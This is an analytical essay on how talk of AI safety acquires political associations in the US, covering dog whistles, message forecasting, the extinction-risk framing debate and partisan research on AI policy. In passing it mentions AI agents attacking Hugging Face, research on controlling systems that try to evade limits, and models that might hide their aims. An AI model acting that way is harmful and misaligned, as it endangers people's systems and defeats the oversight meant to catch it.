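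Several audiences often hear the same statement at once, a problem that even a speaker with perfect information cannot solve. Social media researchers call this context collapse. Pinar Yildirim, a marketing scholar, told Knowledge at Wharton that politicians make attention-grabbing statements for their core supporters while knowing that swing voters may hear them too. In her account, news coverage determines which remarks spread.

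In the example, each audience has its own estimates of who says what. Engineers may have heard "AI safety" equally often from left and right, so the phrase leaves them at 50%, while viewers of political news go to 75%. No single wording produces the right inference in both audiences. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, for example, seemed too soft on China to Sacks and could easily seem hostile to China in Beijing.

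### Accidental signals and dog whistles

When one audience hears something in a statement that another misses, people often accuse the speaker of using a dog whistle. The philosopher Jennifer Saul traces the term to opinion polling. In 1988 a pollster used "Dog Whistle Effect" for cases in which a small change in a question produced very different results, because respondents heard something that the researchers did not. The term therefore first described an accident, and only later came mainly to mean a deliberate trick by politicians or their staff.

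Saul classifies dog whistles as intentional or unintentional, and as overt or covert. The intended listeners recognize the hidden message in an overt dog whistle. A covert one affects listeners without their noticing, for example by stirring a racial prejudice that they would reject if the speaker appealed to it openly.

*An account of overt intentional dogwhistling* (2022) explains why politicians are tempted to use dog whistles. They have to address audiences with different values in the same speech, a situation known as context collapse. They can exploit it by using a phrase that only one audience understands, which lets them please that audience without offending the rest.

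The linguists Henderson and McCready draw another distinction, based on what the hidden part of a dog whistle does. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) uses it to classify a large glossary of examples. Some dog whistles only signal what kind of person is speaking, through a symbol, a group's name for itself, or a reference that requires inside knowledge. Others also change the message, often by standing in for the name of a group, as when an American politician says "inner city" to mean Black neighborhoods.

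Much AI safety jargon could act as a signal of the first kind. A speaker who says "p(doom)", meaning her estimate of the probability of catastrophe, makes the same claim as one who says "the chance of disaster", but also reveals that she spends time among people who talk that way. The term would be a deliberate dog whistle only if she chose it so that insiders would recognize her and others would not.

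"AI safety" usually works in the opposite way to a dog whistle. A politician who uses a dog whistle wants friends to hear an extra message and opponents to miss it. When an engineer says "AI safety", she and her colleagues think of a kind of work, while hostile strangers hear a reference to effective altruism or censorship. To show that she meant them to hear it, a critic would need evidence beyond the term's political effect, such as an email about the choice of words or a habit of changing terms to suit the audience.

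### How well professionals forecast

If professional persuaders can reliably predict how audiences will react, an AI safety group could hire them. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether they can. They collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, including marijuana, student debt and border security. The messages were all arguments that campaigners had used, taken from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts.

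To measure the messages' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read none, and compared their opinions. They then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue improved predictions.

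Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. Stafford, drawing on an interview with Broockman, adds that they didn't agree with one another. So there seems to be no professional consensus, even a mistaken one, for a newcomer to learn.

The test was hard because campaigners had already thought each message worth using. Practitioners may be better at rejecting a terrible message than at choosing among decent ones. The study also tested predictions about persuasion, and a consultant who can't predict whether a message will change minds might still know which party it will remind people of.

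Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock (2024) found a similar problem with theories of persuasion. They analyzed a complete archive of experiments on political advertisements, including those that found no effect, and concluded that the usual theories about what makes an advertisement work predict little and depend on the context. The advertisements' effects still differed by small but useful amounts. Campaigns that can pay for experiments can find out which advertisements work better, so testing favors the side with more money, which in AI policy may well be the industry.

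For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages about wearing masks during the pandemic would affect Republicans and Democrats separately. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, although everyone expected larger effects than occurred. The forecasters were much further off about Democrats than about Republicans, partly because the messages had no effect on Democrats. Seven messages are a small basis for judging expertise, but the result suggests that it can sometimes help.

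Some speakers hope to avoid the problem by giving each audience its own version of the message. Stafford reanalyzed data from a study of advertisements that generative AI had tailored to people's personalities. Which advertisement people saw mattered far more than whether it was personalized. The study looked at personality rather than party, but it suggests looking first for a message that works on most people.

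### Language models as forecasters

A campaigner can now ask a language model how people would react to a message. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, using 70 US survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They described imaginary Americans to GPT-4, had it answer as each would after reading a given text, and compared the average answers between texts. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies still unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model was not just repeating results from its training data.

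However, Steve Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study for general readers, reports that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that averaging the model's forecasts with human ones gave more accurate predictions than either alone, and that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants.

Differences between the tasks may explain why these predictions succeeded where the practitioners' failed. Pooling many forecasts cancels out individual errors, while Broockman and colleagues looked at how well each person did. The 70 experiments also covered many subjects and kinds of text, which probably made large effects easier to tell from small ones. Correlations were lower in Ashokkumar and colleagues' second archive, 15 megastudies that each tested many treatments against one another, though they were still comparable to those of pooled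 experts. A campaigner choosing among ten versions of one argument faces a task more like predicting the results of a megastudy.

AI safety is also a difficult subject for such a forecast. Bickley warns that simulated respondents may be especially poor guides to new issues and fast-moving events. A model whose training ended in June 2026 would have no data on the attack on Hugging Face. Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, may forecast better, but their training data also omits the latest events. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes more generally that simulated answers sometimes approximate real ones but are unreliable. A speaker with fifty drafts could sensibly use a model to discard the weakest ones, then test the remaining few on people.

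### Softened or plain statements of extinction risk

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have long disagreed about whether to say so. Many in policy work talk about nearer or more familiar dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, because they expect officials to dismiss talk of extinction as extreme. Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that they have misjudged their audience and should say what they believe.

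Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to be frank. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and spoke of a superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that could begin within three years. Soares thinks listeners copy a speaker's embarrassment, so they will treat belief in extinction risk as shameful if the speaker presents it that way.

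His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. He and Yudkowsky also lost track of whom they had asked.

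The argument is clearest in the case of SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares says it did little more than require AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. One drafter, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that the bill was already slightly too controversial. But Soares noticed that politicians such as JD Vance discussed AI regulation as a way for big companies to shut out competitors. He reasoned that people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports, so listeners looked for another motive.

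That is a plausible inference from alternatives, of the kind linguists describe. But listeners who knew the legislature might equally have concluded that the drafters asked for little because they thought they couldn't get more. A bill's opponents also have their own reasons for talking about regulatory capture, whatever its drafters say.

In the forum discussion, one critic asked who would have supported a stronger bill after opposing a weak one, since the companies and investors who lobbied against the weak one surely would not have. Soares answered that he had no firm view on whether his version would have passed. He recalled thinking at the time that it would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he said this could be hindsight. He and his friend were therefore partly disagreeing about what the bill was for. Two people could agree on every prediction and still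 choose different words if one wanted a law this year and the other wanted people to discuss extinction.

Another participant had helped write a report in 2023 and met fierce resistance to the words "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). By 2025, this person said, frank language no longer met that resistance. Soares's friend argued that the success of plain speech in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. A skeptic of the essay thought opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had improved, which would have helped both blunt and cautious speakers.

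Plain speech also differs from speaker to speaker. One participant who put the risk nearer 25% said he couldn't honestly declare that AI development "should stop", because some ways of stopping it might make matters worse. Soares was not asking anyone to feign certainty. He distinguishes a statement's content from its tone and accepts that arrogance can provoke a backlash.

### What would count as evidence

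Soares admits that the story of SB 1047 didn't settle his disagreement with his friend, since each found support in it. In Bayesian terms, the veto was about equally likely whichever of them was right, so like "AI security" in the example, it shouldn't have changed anyone's view. The same thing happened when Vance was asked whether the government could pause AI if it got out of control, and said he didn't know because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance was set on a race, while Soares thought he was finally discussing the real problem.

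Later anecdotes are more dramatic but no more decisive. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the book persuaded Representative Greg Casar to take the risk of extinction seriously, and that in autumn 2026 about six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting Soares was having with a colleague of theirs and asked how much time was left. By then AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning, so lawmakers might have been just as eager to meet someone who had spent years talking only about cyberattacks. Mowshowitz also quotes an enthusiastic observer of a Senate hearing that season, who said one senator asked whether to outlaw AI systems that build their own successors. The senators may not have discussed extinction, however.

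A survey experiment could test some of the claims separately. Participants would read a short statement by the same invented speaker, but researchers would randomly vary the danger she described (terrorists with AI-designed weapons, or extinction), the remedy she proposed (annual reports, or a halt to the most advanced systems) and her manner (assured, or apologetic). Participants would then say whether they supported the remedy, why they thought she wanted it, and which party she probably belonged to.

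If Soares is right, people should be most suspicious of the speaker who predicts extinction but asks only for reports, and they should respond better to the assured speaker than to the apologetic one. Advocates of softening should expect predictions of extinction to reduce support whatever the speaker's proposed remedy or manner. With 6,000 participants, each simple comparison would have 3,000 people in each group. Testing whether predicting extinction and proposing a mild remedy is an especially bad combination would take about four times as many people for the same precision.

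Lawmakers may not respond as voters do, so an advocacy group could run a second trial by writing to all of America's roughly 7,400 state legislators. A random half would get a letter about extinction and the other half a letter about AI-assisted weapons, each signed by someone who sincerely fears both dangers. The group would count replies, meetings and, later, sponsors for a bill. If only about 2% replied to one letter, as in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, the trial could probably detect a 3% reply rate to the other, but not a much smaller difference.

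Before the trials, both sides would need to agree on what counts as success and write down their predictions, including which result would change their minds. Neither trial could show whether years of blunt statements gradually make an idea respectable, the benefit Soares remembers expecting for SB 1047. The results also wouldn't justify stating a belief one doesn't hold, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely shouldn't sign the letter about extinction even if it did better.

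## Which technical topics carry political associations

Some technical topics, such as bias in hiring software, already remind many voters of a political party. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer) and robustness (a system's ability to keep working when conditions change or someone tries to trick it) are unlikely to have that effect. A speaker who can't predict how an audience will hear "AI safety" can talk about one of these two topics instead.

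A topic free of party association should pass three tests:

- The party test: supporters of different parties have similar views on it.
- The name test: a listener who hears its name learns nothing about the speaker's side.
- The funding test: governments of different parties keep paying for it under the same name.

The name test is the hardest to apply. Gentzkow and colleagues' method for measuring partisan language in Congress would work on speeches about AI, but nobody seems to have used it for that, so the evidence about names comes mostly from officials' decisions to change them. A program that continues under a new name fails the funding test even if its scientists do the same work as before, because someone in government thought the old name was worth replacing.

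### Party differences among officials and users

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, applied something close to the party test to a long list of policies. They surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials rated how much they agreed that each policy would benefit the country, using a five-point scale scored from −2 to 2.

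The researchers coded party as 0 for Democrats, 1 for independents and 2 for Republicans, so the gap between the two parties is twice the reported coefficient. The table gives the doubled figures, adjusted for the officials' age, gender, education and race and for features of the places they serve. Gaps in parentheses are too small to distinguish from chance.

| Policy | How far Democrats' support exceeds Republicans', in points |
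|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.72 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.32 |
| Wage subsidies where wages fall | 1.28 |
| Stricter rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 0.79 |
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring and promotion | 0.77 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.73 |
| Rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair | 0.61 |
| Subsidies for making chips and AI hardware | 0.52 |
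| Stricter data privacy rules | (0.37) |
| A ban on facial recognition by police | (0.26) |

(The article's text omits the minus sign from the coefficient for wage subsidies, which would make Republicans the keener supporters. The tables show the reverse.)

The widest gaps concern taxes and welfare, which the parties were fighting over long before AI. Democratic and Republican officials also disagreed about hiring audits, though apparently not because they disagreed about the risk of bias. When Hatz and colleagues asked whether AI would increase bias and discrimination in the officials' communities, the two parties had much the same expectations (the party coefficient was −0.001). Some of this agreement is shared uncertainty, because about a fifth of officials answered "I don't know", which the researchers counted as neutral.

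The item about safe, robust and fair systems is hard to interpret because it combines a word that Republicans may dislike with two that they may not, and the answers don't show which word an official was reacting to. A majority of officials still supported the policy.

The figures also have a statistical weakness, because each official saw only five of the fifteen specific policies and the researchers had to estimate about two-thirds of the answers to those questions. Strictly speaking, the coefficients describe only 2022, since the model allows the party gap to differ between the two surveys. The gap on regulation in general seems to have narrowed afterwards, from 32 points to 16. Agreement rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

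Ordinary users disagree less about what AI systems themselves should do. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important four features would be in choosing an AI service. Americans gave accuracy an average of 6.02, measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content 5.65, efforts to reduce bias 5.54, and output that promotes positive social values 4.55. Germans rated all four lower but also rated the promotion of social values lowest.

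Among Americans, neither party nor ideology predicted how much people valued measures against dangerous content, though women rated these measures 0.69 points higher than men did. People who leaned Democratic rated the promotion of social values 0.26 points higher than others did. Ideology predicted ratings on bias, but party did not. Those ratings fell by 0.11 with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale, a difference of about two-thirds of a point between the most liberal and most conservative respondents. As in Eichen and colleagues' poll, controlling for ideology probably hides part of the gap between the parties.

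In Germany, supporters of the Greens rated all four features higher than other Germans did, and they stood out more on reducing bias than Democrats did in the United States. In the separate results for each country, Germans on the left placed more value on promoting social values, while the link between ideology and support for this feature was close to zero in the United States. These results don't support Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's claim that ideology has more influence on support for the feature in the United States.

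This is encouraging for someone who wants to talk about preventing dangerous output, but the question didn't mention a government, a law or a company. People who want a safe product may still object when an official defines "harmful".

### How a bill became partisan or avoided it

The surveys show which policies divide the parties but not how a topic acquires its political associations. The best evidence on that comes from Jacobson and colleagues, who looked for their four partisan triggers (problem definition, policy tool, advocates and policy area) in four AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022.

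Idaho's law covered software that estimates how likely a defendant is to flee or reoffend if released before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were free of bias, and supporters warned that algorithms could introduce racial discrimination. Opponents replied that the racial bias didn't exist, or that the bail system, which the software would help replace, was the real source of unfairness. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then changed his argument. "At a minimum we need transparency," he told the committee. The legislature removed the bias requirement, kept public access to the tools' data and documents, and passed the bill unanimously.

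The bill won votes after its focus changed from bias to openness. But the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, had also helped draft the bill and testified for it. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail. In a state that Republicans dominate, support from an established industry may have mattered as much as the new wording.

In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, legislators proposed that companies relying only on AI to select people for in-person interviews should report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The proposal carried no penalties, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. The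 second law addressed racial bias instead of privacy and required a report instead of a notice, and either change could have caused the opposition.

Colorado's party split over regulating algorithms narrowed between 2021 and 2022. The 2021 law required insurers to test their pricing algorithms for discrimination. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified in favor, ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for major changes, and no academics appeared. The vote split along party lines. The 2022 law was stricter and paused police and school purchases of facial recognition. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted yes.

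Jacobson and colleagues interpret this as subsystem shopping, because supporters avoided a debate purely about criminal justice by combining policing with education. That reading is reasonable, but the two bills differed in almost everything. One restricted private companies with experienced lobbyists, while the other restricted public bodies and sellers who were new to lobbying. Four cases can show how a topic gains or loses a party association, but not how much each trigger contributes.

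In a survey of 129 state legislators, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to something softer. The partisan gap also varied by application. Half of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%, while the parties were 3 points apart on self-driving cars.

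Those large gaps are probably real, but the apparent agreement is less certain. The survey's 2% response rate left only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, chance could produce a difference of up to about 18 points, so the survey would have missed many moderate disagreements. All of the research also dates from before most voters had heard of AI. Jacobson and colleagues warn that the early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them to prevent stronger ones.

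### What governments renamed and what they kept

Official documents from 2025 show which words politicians chose to remove. Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept the name for its first seven months in power, then changed it to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Three days earlier, JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

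The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute doesn't reflect a dispute between the country's main parties, since Labour used both names in government. Ministers may have wanted to please the US government, to separate the institute from arguments about censorship, or simply to describe its priorities. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds work that safety researchers would consider part of their field.

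The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Jacobson and colleagues cite the change as one sign that AI policy had become more contested. The center still kept the job of testing models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

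In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it sought in a new agreement for its outside research partners. NIST instead asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, shows which topics the administration opposed and which it supported. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its main guide to managing AI risks. But the plan also proposed a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ("Control" here means keeping a system within limits even if it tries to evade them.) The plan argued that because engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, military commanders can't safely rely on it when lives are at stake.

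An AI safety researcher would give a different reason for the same work, perhaps that a model no one can explain might be hiding its aims. The administration could fund the research without accepting that argument or using the researcher's term for the work.

DARPA's funding for two AI safety topics has been unusually stable across administrations of both parties. It announced a program on "explainable AI", which is closely related to interpretability, under Barack Obama and ran it through Donald Trump's first term. In 2019, under Trump, it began a program to protect AI from deliberate deception, which continued under Joe Biden. The military purpose of this research may explain the stable funding as much as the topics do, because both parties want weapons that work.

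On the day he published the plan, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology.

The administration kept the word "bias" but changed the kind of bias that officials were supposed to look for. When a civil-rights lawyer says that a model is biased, she usually means that it treats some groups worse than others. A Republican official may mean that engineers have overcorrected for that problem. A promise to "reduce bias in AI" could therefore appeal to both, as long as the speaker doesn't specify which kind.

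### Ten topics compared

The table applies the tests to ten topics. "No evidence found" means what it says, and doesn't count as a pass.

| Topic | Do the parties differ? | Does the name reveal a side? | Do governments of different parties fund or promote it under the same name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | No evidence found | No evidence found | Largely, though DARPA said "explainable AI" |
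| Robustness | Somewhat, but only when a question combines it with safety and fairness | No evidence found | Yes |
| Capability testing | Not on safety testing before release; perhaps on national-security testing | No evidence found | The testing continues, but the institutes have new names |
| Cybersecurity | No evidence found | No evidence found | Mostly, despite a fight over one agency |
| Biosecurity | No evidence found | No evidence found | Yes, for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
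| Bias and fairness | Yes, on audits and reporting | Probably, in the case of "fairness" | No |
| Content moderation | Not on blocking dangerous AI output; yes on social media | Probably | No |
| Alignment to human values | Slightly, on promoting social values | No evidence found | Partly; Labour funds "alignment", while Trump's plan prefers "control" |
| Open-weight release | No evidence found | No evidence found | Yes, as a policy of permitting it |
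| Data centers | Yes, with Democrats more opposed | No evidence found | Yes |

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is probably the safest topic for a speaker who wants to discuss catastrophe, since a Labour government, Biden and Trump have all supported it. She could describe what the testers do without naming their office. The entry on capability testing draws on the AI Policy Institute poll described earlier.

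Cybersecurity can carry political associations even though both parties support protecting networks. The main civilian agency for it, created during Trump's first term, mostly protects power grids and water systems from hackers. But it also worked on election misinformation, which drew it into the dispute over content moderation. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by almost $500 million, accusing it of censorship.

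A discussion of biosecurity can also drift from a neutral topic to a partisan one. Biden's administration required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Trump's plan calls for such screening too. The origin of the coronavirus and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are much more partisan subjects, so a speaker who moves from DNA orders to the pandemic is probably no longer on a neutral topic.

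Open-weight release means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. In 2024 Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting the practice for the time being, and Trump's AI plan encourages it. AI companies are more clearly divided over it than the parties are, since some sell access to closed models and others benefit from free ones. That could change if a party came to see open models as helping China.

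Interpretability has the fewest visible political associations, but perhaps only because few people outside the field have heard of it. Anthropic also specializes in it, so if attacks on the company ever persuade ordinary Republicans, those voters could begin to distrust the research too. The term "interpretability" would also stop being neutral if it suddenly became popular with one side, for the same reason given for "AI security" in the previous section.

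### When the choice of what to measure is political

A technically sound measurement can still be contentious because someone has to choose what to measure. In September 2025, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published a comparison of leading American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center tested the models' skill, their resistance to attack, and how often they repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated these claims far more often. The same procedure would work with misleading claims from any government, including the U.S. government.

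Evaluating a model's bias in domestic politics is hard, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about what an unbiased answer is. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) reviews several methods. One is to give the model a political quiz, and most models score as left-libertarian. Another is to measure whether talking to the model changes how people vote. In one experiment from early 2024, conversations with language models moved people up to two percentage points toward Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

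Stray argues that neither result proves unfairness. If the voters changed their minds because they heard better arguments, the shift was legitimate. Training a model to have no effect on votes would be worse, since such a model might hide facts or even lie to keep people from changing their minds. Saying only true things is not enough either, because a model can mislead by leaving facts out.

His alternative is "maximum equal approval". Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view. People can say yes to that more easily than they can agree with the answer. The best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that all sides approve of equally. He adapts the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute in a way its main participants accept.

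Suppose that researchers test three answers to a question about immigration on supporters of the two main parties and on a group of libertarians who agree with neither. (These numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Libertarians who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If only the two parties count as sides, B wins with 60% approval from each. If libertarians also count, C wins, because it is the only answer that all three groups accept equally. The survey data and the rule are the same in both cases, so the result depends on a decision about who deserves to count as a side, which the rule doesn't specify.

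Stray accepts that someone must decide which positions to include, since a model that gave flat-earthers equal time would be tiresome. He would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people. The method is still better than having a few engineers judge fairness, because anyone can inspect the list of sides and argue about it. The "woke AI" order demands neutrality but names only one side's ideology as a threat to it, so a company could satisfy officials of one party and still fail an equal-approval survey.

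Data centers seem far more concrete than neutrality, but descriptions of them can also carry political associations. An engineer can measure a data center's electricity use without taking sides, but she then has to decide whether to present it as a source of carbon emissions, a cause of higher household bills, a strain on the local grid or necessary for keeping up with China. Given the party differences over the environment and China described earlier, her choice can make the same measurement sound left-leaning or right-leaning.

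Voters decided local measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports data center opponents' claim that restrictions won the vast majority of these votes. Cato objects that this claim is incomplete, because 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and they ranged from outright bans to rules about zoning or approval. Its account doesn't include a breakdown of the votes by party. Trump has won Ohio in three presidential elections, so it would be surprising if all 21 had passed without Republican votes, but individual towns can vote very differently from their state.

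In election polls that Cato cites, less than 1% of voters in an October poll called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress, while 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called them a crucial or major factor. These results are consistent, since a voter can consider many issues major factors but only one the most important. Those who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were also more likely to vote Democratic, so the subject seems to have acquired some party association among voters, even though Biden and Trump both offered federal land for building data centers.

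Jacobson and colleagues' triggers help explain what happened after the vote. Cato supports data centers and opposes most AI regulation, but it says local communities should decide, even when they reject a project. It treats the ballot measures as land-use policy, where a libertarian can defend a town's right to say no. Bernie Sanders took the results as a reason to call for a national ban, and Cato objected at once. The subject was still data centers, but the proposal was now a federal ban, and it came from a socialist senator.

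## Whether AI safety can be kept out of party politics

Most of what AI safety advocates ask for, including mandatory tests and treaties, is political, so they can't stay out of politics. They can still hope that Republicans and Democrats won't take opposite sides, but they disagree about how much to give up to prevent that. This debate is almost entirely American, since it assumes two parties that take turns in power.

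### The argument for avoiding party associations

The case for avoidance has three premises:

- AI safety laws need the support of whoever governs.
- When one party owns an issue, the other party resists it.
- What advocates say and do affects whether one party comes to own AI safety.

If all three are true, advocates have a good reason to avoid partisan associations. Their biggest fear is that one party will come to oppose safety measures as part of its identity. That party would eventually win an election and could then repeal any safety laws the other had passed.

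*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay, makes its case with an analogy. An astronomer discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She warns the public on television and testifies before Congress, but she also posts about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people start to wonder how serious the asteroid can be if she has time for zoning, and they come to see her warning as one more political cause.

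The essay separates "load-bearing" politics, which a movement can't avoid because it is the movement's purpose, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. For AI safety, load-bearing politics includes licensing, treaties and rules on computing power, while hobby politics includes opinions on immigration, feminism, the Middle East and whether San Francisco should build more housing. Outsiders judge advocates as a group, so one person's posts about the Middle East can damage the whole movement's credibility.

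The essay proposes three rules. AI safety organizations should take no official positions on other subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety. People in more public roles should say less about their other causes. Advocates should deliberately recruit champions in both parties, because universal language alone won't keep an issue neutral.

The exception for endorsements is large. Nearly every candidate for Congress belongs to a party, so a group that endorses candidates based on their positions on AI safety will soon have a partisan record, even if it never mentions another subject.

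### Who has to agree

The November 2026 midterms showed how much one party can do alone after an unusually large victory. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reports that Democrats won 56% of the House vote and Republicans 42%. Democrats were on course for as many as 260 of the 435 seats. Political Wire's *See How Much Democrats Gained* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that they also flipped nine Senate seats, which should raise their total from 47 to 56.

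That is still not enough to pass a federal AI law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, including 290 votes in the House. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Even after their best result in half a century, Democrats need some Republican senators to pass a bill, and then either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

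The premise is weaker for other goals. Blocking a bill in the Senate takes only 41 votes, so Democrats alone could stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. States can also pass their own laws, and three-quarters of Americans will soon have a Democratic governor, up from 57% before the election. The Cato Institute warns that one state's AI safety law could in effect become a national rule, though an advocate of strict rules might want that outcome.

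A policy that one party adopts alone may not last. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### Whether the other party resists

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, garrison (2026) denies that partisan backing hurts a popular cause. On this view, adopting a popular position makes a politician look better without making the position look worse. The post gives several examples. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what garrison calls the "Minneapolis occupation", under fierce partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. Republican attacks on Biden's handling of the border didn't make him want looser controls. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which read the license plates of passing cars, many right-wing users agreed with him, in replies along the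 lines of "Bernie sucks, but this is based" ("based" is slang for admirably frank).

The post makes this claim only about issues as popular and salient as regulating AI companies has become. It also accepts that more hostility on the right would be bad, and recommends funding right-wing groups that worry about AI. Its disagreement with the essay on second causes is therefore fairly narrow. Both argue for allies in each party, but garrison would welcome openly partisan ones because they have many of the largest audiences. Trump may be the only person who can order a pause, and garrison thinks he will act only if the issue becomes too important to ignore.

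These examples are anecdotes, and a skeptic could choose others. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, without any Republican votes. NPR describes the 2010 election, in which Republicans gained 64 House seats, as a backlash against it. The law has since become more popular, which supports garrison's argument over the long run, but Republicans spent years trying to repeal it. The post's examples also mostly show presidents responding to public opinion, so they are little evidence of whether a party's voters will accept an idea they associate with the other party.

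Polls on AI give the resistance premise mixed support. Pew found that Republican concern about AI has fallen since 2023, while Democratic concern has risen. But between February–March and June–July 2026, while Democratic candidates were making AI a campaign issue, Republicans moved slightly toward regulation, the opposite of what the premise predicts. The share of Republicans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 5 points, and the share who thought it had done about the right amount fell by 7.

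Some Republican politicians moved further than their voters. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the epicenter of AI development. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that he later announced Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers, although an advocacy group found that it was still issuing some. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri endorsed a national moratorium on data centers after the election, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. Sanders's earlier call for something very similar evidently didn't deter him.

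Data centers are an easy case for garrison, though. People can see and hear them, and can judge a proposed one without asking which party supports it. Most voters couldn't judge a rule on testing frontier models for signs of deception, so they would probably rely more on party cues. The resistance premise could therefore be false for data centers and true for the proposals that matter most to people who fear catastrophe.

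Even on a polarized issue, modest measures can win votes from both parties. American parties have fought over guns for decades, yet 15 Republican senators voted for a modest gun law in 2022. An advocate who would be satisfied with testing and incident reports has less to fear from polarization than one who wants a worldwide halt.

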